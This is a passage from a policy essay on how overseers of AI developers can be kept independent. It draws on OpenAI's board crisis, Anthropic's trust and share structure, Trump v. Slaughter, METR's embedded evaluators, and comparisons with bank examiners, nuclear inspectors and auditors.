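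Sharing the power to remove an evaluator between the public and a developer would not be enough, because the developer notices every harsh report while the public rarely finds out about a concealed problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the post is worth $400,000 to the evaluator. A public body would dismiss them for hiding a problem but has only a 10% chance of finding out, so they can expect to lose $40,000 by hiding it. The developer reads every report and has a 50% chance of ending the evaluator's access after a harsh one, so they can expect to lose $200,000 by reporting the problem honestly. The evaluator therefore has much more reason to please the developer than the public.

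### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors chose their own successors. No investor or employee had a legal right to remove them. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

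The directors' legal security did not protect them, because the company was worth little without its staff. Employees and investors could therefore remove the board in practice, and both groups had a lot of money at stake. This doesn't show that the board was right. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal, and many employees may sincerely have thought he was the better leader.

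The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. One of them, Helen Toner, gave detailed examples six months later, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but by then it was too late for outsiders to defend the board. Bentham's public opinion tribunal can protect an overseer as well as condemn one, but only if the public learns the overseer's reasons while the dispute is still going on.

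OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 put more of the board's powers in writing. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But normally Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule Altman, who stayed on as chief executive after the board that dismissed him was replaced.

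Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so using their power of removal might mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the company's board without a vote. This separates both men from the company, but the foundation's other directors still help decide who serves alongside them.

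The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the closest to an outside check, because they supervise the charity and own no shares in OpenAI. OpenAI could ask them to loosen the terms. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, it "wouldn't surprise" him if the company did so. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters can ultimately remove them, as Bentham wanted, though few people choose an attorney general because of OpenAI.

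### Anthropic's trustees

The main power of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have elected their own successors since then. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment.

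Annual renewal makes it easy to drop a trustee quietly. The other trustees decide, which is safer than letting the company decide because they own no Anthropic shares. But a trustee who wants to stay has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the majority. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original five. Some departures had obvious explanations, such as Christiano's move to a US government job. Anthropic said only that two others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had "concluded their terms". Unless the trust publishes reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a trustee wanted to leave or the other trustees wanted a replacement.

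Other people can also change the trust itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three original ways to amend it:

- The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and directors could agree on one, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

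Anthropic called the third a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this provision and to another that lets the company and some large stockholders enforce the trust agreement. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement is still not public.

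A good argument for a failsafe is that, without one, five people could choose most of the board of an extremely powerful company, and nobody could remove them if they chose badly. Bentham would have disliked that too. But a stockholder veto gives the final say to people who profit from the decisions the trust is supposed to restrain.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shifted power towards its seven founders. They jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the ordinary voting shares carry the rest, so the founders decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the initial filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust's directors supervise some of the same people who can override the trustees.

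The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their financial interest but doesn't remove it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price of $83, a founder who kept a fifth of them would have about $4 billion. Bentham advised planning for the worst person who might hold the power, and that advice applies even if the founders may well care more about safety than the average investor does.

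Vacancies can also weaken the trust. In early October, one of the four board seats it fills was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but an overseer with a bare majority needs to keep all its seats filled.

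The trust should become stronger over time. The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust's independence is therefore most doubtful in the next few years, when the company may face its hardest decisions about how fast to proceed.

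### When the president can dismiss the regulator

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, including against technology companies. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, the dismissal letters instead said that the commissioners' service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

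On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that requiring the president to have cause to remove FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected those commissioners and, by extension, the heads of many other agencies. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Court treated three agency functions as executive powers that the president must control: making binding rules about private conduct, deciding cases within an agency, and suing on the government's behalf.

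The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". In a second ruling that day, it said that the administration had dismissed a Federal Reserve governor without letting her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have this protection. An AI regulator could claim a similar need for independence, but it has no comparable history.

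Under the ruling, Congress probably cannot give a commission the power to block dangerous AI models and also protect its members from being fired by the president. The government already has reasons to want American developers to win. The president could fire a commissioner for delaying an important release, even though Congress created the commission to make such decisions.

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling with an argument similar to Bentham's, in which a chain of dismissal makes officials answerable to voters. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes him as saying that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". But Bentham let the legislature and voters remove officials directly, without waiting for a single leader to act. In Roberts's version, voters who think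 the president was wrong to dismiss an AI regulator can respond only at the next presidential election, when they will also be voting on taxes, wars and other issues.

Congress still has some ways to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or more than a simple majority. Their effect depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. If a developer needs the commission's approval to release a model, a president who empties the commission also blocks the release. If the developer may release the model unless the commission objects, an empty commission cannot stop it. A legislature worried about political pressure should require approval, at least for the most dangerous models, though a badly run commission could then delay useful products for months.

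Congress could also create an inspector that reports to it and has no enforcement power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, works this way. Its head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred the head from carrying out executive functions because only Congress could remove them. An AI inspector on this model could examine developers and publish its findings, but someone else would have to stop a release.

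### What happens when voters choose regulators directly?

American electricity regulation offers a way to test Roberts's argument. State commissions set the prices that many utilities may charge. In most states the governor or legislature appoints the commissioners, but voters elect them in about ten.

In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that appointing regulators bundles electricity prices with every other issue in an election. If 95% of voters choose a governor because of schools and taxes, a governor who appoints commissioners friendly to the utilities loses few votes and may gain donations. If voters elect the commissioners separately, electricity is the main issue on which candidates can compete, so a candidate who favours the utilities is at a disadvantage. Using data from 1960 to 1997, they found that states with elected regulators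 had lower residential electricity prices.

In Georgia, for example, two challengers who had campaigned against rising electricity bills each won more than 60% of the vote in November 2025 and took seats on the state's commission. Under Besley and Coate's theory, voters would have found it much harder to express the same anger by electing a new governor.

Their statistical evidence is limited because states rarely change how they choose commissioners, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between states. Low prices are also not always good for consumers in the long run. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in *Public Utility Regulation and Bond Ratings* (1995) that utilities had lower bond ratings in states with elected commissioners. Lower ratings make borrowing more expensive, which may lead a utility to put off maintenance or new power stations.

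The threat of removal can also distort decisions as an election approaches. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election drew nearer. They attributed at least 1,800 extra years of imprisonment in their sample to this effect. Voters hear about a lenient sentence when the offender commits another crime, but they rarely hear about one that was too harsh.

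These studies support Bentham's idea that separate, direct accountability to voters can weaken an industry's influence, but they don't make a strong case for electing AI regulators. Voters see what they owe for electricity every month, but they have no similar way to notice a one in a thousand chance of disaster. They might punish a regulator for delaying a popular product and never learn what the delay had prevented. Companies could also pay for the campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

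### How to get rid of an evaluator

A developer can remove an outside evaluator by disabling its accounts. Facebook did this in August 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising and misinformation on its platform. It said the researchers were collecting data in ways that violated users' privacy, and pointed to its privacy settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not require Facebook to act against the researchers, but they had already lost their accounts.

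Publicity gives a well-known AI evaluator some protection. If Anthropic had ended METR's access just after METR's November assessment, journalists would have asked what METR had found. A small, little-known evaluator has much less protection. A developer can also avoid a public argument by answering questions slowly, narrowing the scope of the next assessment or letting a contract expire, each of which can have the same effect as a dismissal without looking like one.

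Guaranteeing overseers access by law would remove the strongest threat against them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over all the work of building better ones, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. Anthropic already admits embedded evaluators voluntarily, but a legal duty would prevent its future management from reversing that decision and would also bind competitors that had never agreed to admit them.

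Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal won little support elsewhere. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September essay on the subject. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

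The source of a proposal is a good reason to read it suspiciously, but its terms matter more. A law could require every developer to admit evaluators but let each developer choose and dismiss its own. Anthropic could then legally replace a tough evaluator with a lenient one, and Sacks's accusation would have some merit. If an independent office chose and dismissed the evaluators instead, the law would reduce Anthropic's power as well as that of other developers.

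The EU AI Act comes closer to that arrangement. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that dislikes the experts' findings cannot remove them, but the experts depend on the Commission, which has its own reasons to be lenient with European companies.

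### Rules for ending an appointment

A long term protects an overseer only if it can't be renewed. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), Clare Leaver argued that regulators who want to seem competent may appease an interest group so that it doesn't draw attention to their mistakes, and evidence from American utility commissions supported her model. An evaluator hoping for renewal has the same reason to appease a developer. A single two-year assignment, with no immediate return to the same developer, would reduce this pressure, but the oversight body would lose some expertise because a new team would have to learn the company's systems every two years.

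Evaluators should be removable during that term, but only for listed reasons, such as leaking secrets, inventing results, hiding a conflict of interest or failing to do the work. Reaching a harsh conclusion should not be on the list. Rules like these can also protect a mediocre evaluator, because mediocrity is hard to prove. Bentham objected to relying on trials for the same reason. A fixed end date limits how long a mediocre evaluator can stay.

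A developer needs to act quickly if it suspects that an evaluator is stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It could suspend the evaluator's access at once, as long as the evaluator's organisation can send a replacement the next day and somebody else decides within ten days whether the suspicion was justified. The developer would then have little to gain from inventing a security problem, because the assessment would continue.

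The decision to remove an overseer should go to a small panel whose members have no shares in AI companies, no job prospects with them and no responsibility for making the national industry succeed. A retired judge and a security specialist might be enough. The panel should let the overseer reply before it decides. The panel must also be removable, preferably by a large majority of a legislature, since a legislature must answer to voters and would find it hard to act quietly.

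In the United States, a listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days, say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any important disagreements from roughly the past two years. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. If the same rule applied to AI developers, one that ended METR's access would have to publish its reasons within four business days, and METR would respond publicly.

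## Do evaluators who work inside a company stay critical of it?

A developer will probably remove evaluators less often if it has to explain each removal in public. But an evaluator who stays may come to like the company's staff and hope to be asked for another assessment, and neither feeling is likely to appear on a declaration of interests.

In *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), Bentham counted sympathy, reputation and the wish to be in a particular person's good graces as interests, alongside money and power. He had also observed, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), that kindness to a few people can conflict with kindness to many. An evaluator who softens a finding to spare an overworked safety team puts kindness to perhaps twenty people ahead of the interests of everyone the model might harm.

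Bentham's usual remedies don't work well on friendship, because a rule that makes evaluators sell their shares can't make them stop liking someone. Penalties for concealment don't affect sincere agreement with the company, which Kwak calls cultural capture. A designer can still decide who gets the posting, how long they stay and whose respect they need. Publicity helps with the last, because evaluators who sign a report want outside experts to think well of it. But Bentham knew that colleagues' opinion can outweigh the public's, and an evaluator inside a company spends every day with its staff.

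### What METR's staff can see at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, so they can watch how the company trains models and runs its safeguards.

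Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, since people often mention problems in conversation that nobody has written down. But these conversations inevitably carry the risk that the team and the employees will become friends, which could make the team less critical of the company.

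Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture (their internal structure). It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak it by accident, but it can make exceptions when the architecture matters to a risk. METR's other employees, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work. The team can publish its opinion of whether a redaction was justified, but Anthropic makes the final decision on what it may redact.

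The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had called for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff. It also called for unfiltered communication with a company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report. Anthropic's terms come close on access, but the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, which would not cover the architecture.

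### Is METR like a bank examiner?

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. The two jobs are similar because banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than outsiders do, but the examiners and the METR team have different powers. The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at nuclear power plants are a useful second comparison.

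| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | The law requires it | It signed a contract |
| What their employer can do about a danger | Order the bank to change | Order the plant to shut down | Publish a report |
| Who sees the findings | Usually only the regulator and the bank | Mostly the public | The public, apart from redactions |

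Gyges attacked the comparison with bank supervisors in September, after Amodei first made it. Bank supervisors, Gyges argued, work for the government and can help put people in prison, whereas METR's staff would mostly be spending time with "their friends or their boss' friends". Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. So METR's staff may meet the people they assess even in their own office.

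Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that METR knows Anthropic can make it leave. The objection about numbers is weaker than it sounds, because six people at one company is not a small team by the standard of nuclear inspection. NRC's *Benchmarking* reports 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, or about two at each. But specialists in the NRC's regional offices support these inspectors, and a nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI company.

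Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" and accusing METR of complicity for not correcting it. Amodei did not hide that Anthropic was admitting evaluators voluntarily, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had tried in 2024 to dispel the idea that METR officially oversaw the AI companies. The point about power still holds. METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, so its influence depends on whether it is willing to publish something Anthropic will dislike.

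### What went wrong at the New York Fed

Legal powers did not keep bank examiners critical either. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed dozens of its employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

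Beim's report described a culture of groupthink. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that several people told him supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were slow to look for problems or follow them up forcefully. One supervisor told him about seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) adds that officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture" from the report. ICBA had a reason to welcome the story because it represents small banks, which compete with the large ones that the New York Fed supervised.

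Many of the obstacles Beim found were inside the New York Fed. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their bosses. Managers wanted consensus, and each layer of review weakened the findings a little more. Even when an examiner kept a proper distance from the bankers, internal review could turn a serious finding into a mild one.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, after Beim had urged the Fed to hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. She concluded that the bank had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy, and she said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, citing her performance, and a court rejected her whistleblower claim.

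Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. They show how examiners talked when they thought nobody outside was listening, though they can't establish whether she was good at her job. The head of the examiners' team had called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". In a discussion after a meeting about the deal, one of Segarra's colleagues suggested telling Goldman that the examiners' questions were not necessarily criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future.

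These examiners worried about putting Goldman off even though they could have demanded the information. METR's staff can't demand anything, so they have more reason to worry. One team at one bank is limited evidence, but *Senate Hearing 113-570* also mentions troubling accounts from former employees about the examination team at JPMorgan.

Segarra's case also exposes a gap in the Forum's letter, whose signatories want to protect evaluators from retaliation by the companies where they work. Segarra was dismissed by the New York Fed, not by Goldman. An organisation that needs a developer's goodwill has a similar reason to restrain employees who criticise that developer, and the letter's conditions on retaliation would not stop it.

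METR has an advantage over the New York Fed because it publishes its reports. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders could not tell that managers were weakening them. Readers can at least compare METR's reports with the developer's own and with what later happens.

### Moving nuclear inspectors on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records instead of watching people work. The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is much the same. But Congress soon worried that the resident nuclear inspectors would lose their objectivity because they saw the same people every day.

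Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes how the NRC tried to keep its resident inspectors objective. It chose mature and experienced inspectors, tightened their code of conduct, and had regional supervisors contact them often. It aimed for at least two inspectors at each plant, though it couldn't always afford them, and limited each inspector to three years at one plant. According to NRC (2022), inspectors must also tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend.

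The limit on stays has grown much longer since then:

| When | Longest stay at one plant | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 3 years | |
| 1981 | 5 years | Recruitment problems, and no sign that inspectors had lost objectivity |
| From 1998, as a pilot | 7 years | Expected savings of $1.75 million |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the commissioners' decision to make the latest change. Recruitment or cost played a part in every extension. AI evaluators are much scarcer than nuclear engineers, so a limit on how long they stay at one company would come under the same pressure to be extended.

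GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* (1983) opposed compulsory moves altogether. Inspectors who had to move would lose an estimated $7,700 on average, and some would resign instead. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. Inspectors also told GAO that they needed one or two years to know a plant well enough to see when faults that had looked unrelated formed patterns that pointed to a deeper problem. Moving inspectors every few years brings in someone who may notice what the last one had stopped seeing, but who doesn't yet know the plant.

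GAO preferred cheaper measures. Supervisors could visit every month instead of every quarter, and inspectors could get a new supervisor every three years. Inspectors could also occasionally spend two weeks at another plant. One inspector explained why this would help by asking how clean a plant has to be to count as clean, which is hard to judge after seeing only one. An evaluator who knows only Anthropic's safeguards would have the same problem.

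The NRC had not found loss of objectivity among the inspectors to be a significant problem, though GAO noted that the NRC's ways of testing for it were limited. GAO's report describes one clear breach, in which a regional inspector, who visited plants rather than living near them, accepted free entertainment tickets from a utility employee. More recently, the NRC asked several other agencies about their resident staff. None was concerned about objectivity, including the Department of Energy, which sets no limit on stays and has most of its representatives remain at one facility for their whole career. But an agency's confidence in its staff is weak evidence, because people who have come to share a company's outlook would not expect to find anything wrong with their own outlook.

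In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that private auditors reported fewer labor violations at factories they had audited before. Some of those factories may have improved after the first visit, but the finding still fits Congress's fear better than the agencies' confidence.

### What METR admits

METR wrote in a note to the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this dependence had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way.

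METR let each company leave silently at any time before the company approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others dropped out. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called that judgment subjective. Its assurance that nothing important was missing is therefore weaker than it first appears.

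METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. Any careful editor would do the same, but readers cannot tell whether METR would also have cut equally weak claims that flattered the company.

It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies, since none of them would want to be named as having the weakest safeguards. This was probably the concession that hurt the public most, because a customer or legislator would want to know which company that was.

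METR says it stands by its conclusions despite all this. The terms were better than on earlier projects, when companies could approve or block some of its reports. METR also asked for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. But it has long depended on the companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on particular models, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

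### What METR has criticised

In the same month, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. The summary of the results had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

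METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR kept its criticism in an updated version of the review, in which it anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report.

The review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published in October, when Anthropic could still have vetoed it, was harsher. They agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. 春夏冬 reports that they doubted Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one. After reading the private version of Anthropic's report, they also concluded that the company's monitoring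 was weaker than the public version suggested, and they recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for inspectors who notice when a company has left a question unanswered. Its guidelines treat relying on a company's unverified information, or using defensive language about the company, as a possible sign of lost objectivity. They also count hostility to the company as a failure of objectivity.

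METR wrote the May and October reviews from outside, or at least without the access it has now, so they are weak evidence of how working at Anthropic every day affects evaluators. The November assessment is better evidence because METR's staff had by then spent eleven weeks at the company. They still thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold. However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and eleven weeks is too short to test how several years of friendship would affect their judgment.

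The other limit is that in all three months METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR may have been right each time, but a company can tolerate criticism of its arguments as long as the evaluator accepts its conclusion. Nobody yet knows what METR would do if its staff at Anthropic thought a finished model was too dangerous to release, with billions of dollars and their friends' work at stake.

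### How long should an evaluator stay?

A limit on how long evaluators stay inside a company could be shorter in AI than in the nuclear industry. Knowledge of a nuclear plant stays useful for decades because its pipes and pumps change little, but an evaluator's knowledge of how Anthropic monitors its agents may be out of date within a year. METR's November assessment also suggests that a team can reach useful conclusions in a few months.

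METR would have difficulty finding enough people to replace all six members of its team every year. It would need 24 people over four years, nearly all of the 27 technical staff it lists. Some of those staff would be unsuitable because they have close friends at Anthropic, and others work on different companies.

Changing the person in charge may be enough to keep evaluators critical. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese accounting firms, which had to replace the partner leading each audit after a fixed period. Auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in the new partner's first year, as one would expect, and also in the old partner's last year, probably because that partner knew someone else would soon be looking at the work.

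METR could get some of the same benefit by changing its team's leader each year and having the new leader start by rechecking one of the old leader's conclusions. The other members could stay for a full two-year assignment, so the team would keep what it had learned. But changing leaders would not reduce METR's wish to be invited back, which both leaders would share. Nobody who has lived with or dated a senior Anthropic employee should join the team, however long the posting.

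Anthropic's confidentiality rules make GAO's cheaper measures harder to copy. The NRC relied on supervisors outside the plant to notice when an inspector had grown too comfortable. The rule that protects Anthropic's secrets separates METR's team from its colleagues, who are best placed to notice such a change. Anthropic could clear one or two senior METR staff to read everything the team writes, on condition that they never work from Anthropic's offices and that METR replaces them regularly.

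### Who should hear a finding first?

Regular contact with a supervisor helps only if the supervisor wants to hear bad news. At the New York Fed, the examiners' superiors often softened critical findings. METR's managers negotiate with Anthropic over access, so they too have a reason to prefer milder findings.

Each embedded evaluator should therefore be able to send a signed finding directly to someone who does not depend on the company's goodwill. The Forum's letter includes a request for access to the company's board, which would partly meet this need. A board can stop a release, but its members may have shares in the company or friends among its executives. The finding should also go to a public official who can keep it confidential, such as a CAISI staff member. That official may want American companies to win, but does not depend on Anthropic for a job.

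Direct reporting would produce some false alarms. METR's managers may have good reasons to think a colleague is wrong, as Segarra's superiors said she was. They should be able to attach their objections to a finding, but not to delay or rewrite it. An outsider with both sides' arguments and the bank's documents could have determined within days whether Goldman had a firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy, because that was largely a question of fact.

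Evaluators would also need legal protection to use such a channel, because their contracts restrict what they can reveal. California's SB 53 protects a developer's employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. METR's staff are not the developer's employees, so the legislature should extend that protection to embedded evaluators and bar both developers and the evaluators' own employers from punishing them.

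## Can several overseers check one another?

A public official who receives a finding from METR's team and the objections of its managers must still rely on METR alone for an account of what happened inside Anthropic. If a second organisation had seen the same records, it could contradict METR, and METR would know this while writing its report. Bentham would have been wary of adding overseers, because he thought people who share a job usually avoid responsibility for it.

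### Why Bentham distrusted boards

In *Scotch Reform*, a set of letters to Lord Grenville, Bentham wrote, "A board, my Lord, is a screen." It hides members who do bad work and leaves those who do good work with little credit. In 1821 he gave much the same reasons for having a single person draft a code of laws. A member who stays away from a vote takes almost none of the blame, but Bentham reckoned that the absence does half the harm of a wrong vote, because it moves the margin by one vote instead of two.

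Bentham held this view to the end of his life. In what was apparently his last work, he attacked a new bankruptcy court. The Spectator reviewed it in September 1832, three months after his death, and reported that one of his main objections was that the court had several judges. He made an exception for the legislature, which needed many members so that each district could choose and dismiss its own. Even there he wanted only one chamber, since a second would add delay and expense.

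His objection is to several people making one decision. It would apply to four evaluators who published a joint verdict on a model, but much less to four who each signed a separate report. Even with separate reports, each evaluator may take less care because it believes another is looking. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly for this reason. Each evaluator should therefore have to answer a stated question under its own name, even when another is answering it too.

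### When two overseers are harder to buy than one

The modern case for several overseers comes from the economics of capture. In *Separation of Regulators Against Capture* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled a company with two secrets that affect how much the government should pay it. A single regulator who discovers both can sell the company silence about both. If two regulators each look for one secret, each can sell silence about only that one, and neither can be sure how much its silence is worth because it doesn't know what the other has found. This limits the deals they can make with the company, so the government can prevent collusion with smaller rewards to the regulators and less distortion of its rules.

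Splitting the work among evaluators could backfire with AI, because some dangers appear only when someone puts two facts together. Suppose a model can break into its developer's servers, and the developer's monitoring would not detect it. Either fact alone might look manageable. If one evaluator studies the model's abilities and another studies the monitoring, the developer can hide the danger by silencing either of them. It would have to silence both if each evaluator studied both subjects.

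Overlap also raises the chance of discovery, q, in the condition for honest reporting, R + qF ≥ kG. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator who concealed a problem had a 10% chance of being caught and losing $2 million, an expected penalty of $200,000. If a second evaluator has a 50% chance of finding and reporting the problem, the chance of discovery rises to 55% and the expected penalty to $1.1 million. The developer would also pay less for the first evaluator's silence, since the second might reveal the problem anyway.

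Two overseers cannot check each other if they bargain with the developer together, because they then act as a single overseer. This can happen without a secret agreement, since two evaluators who both want the developer to invite them back have the same reason to keep quiet, and each may expect the other to do so.

### Banks with two supervisors

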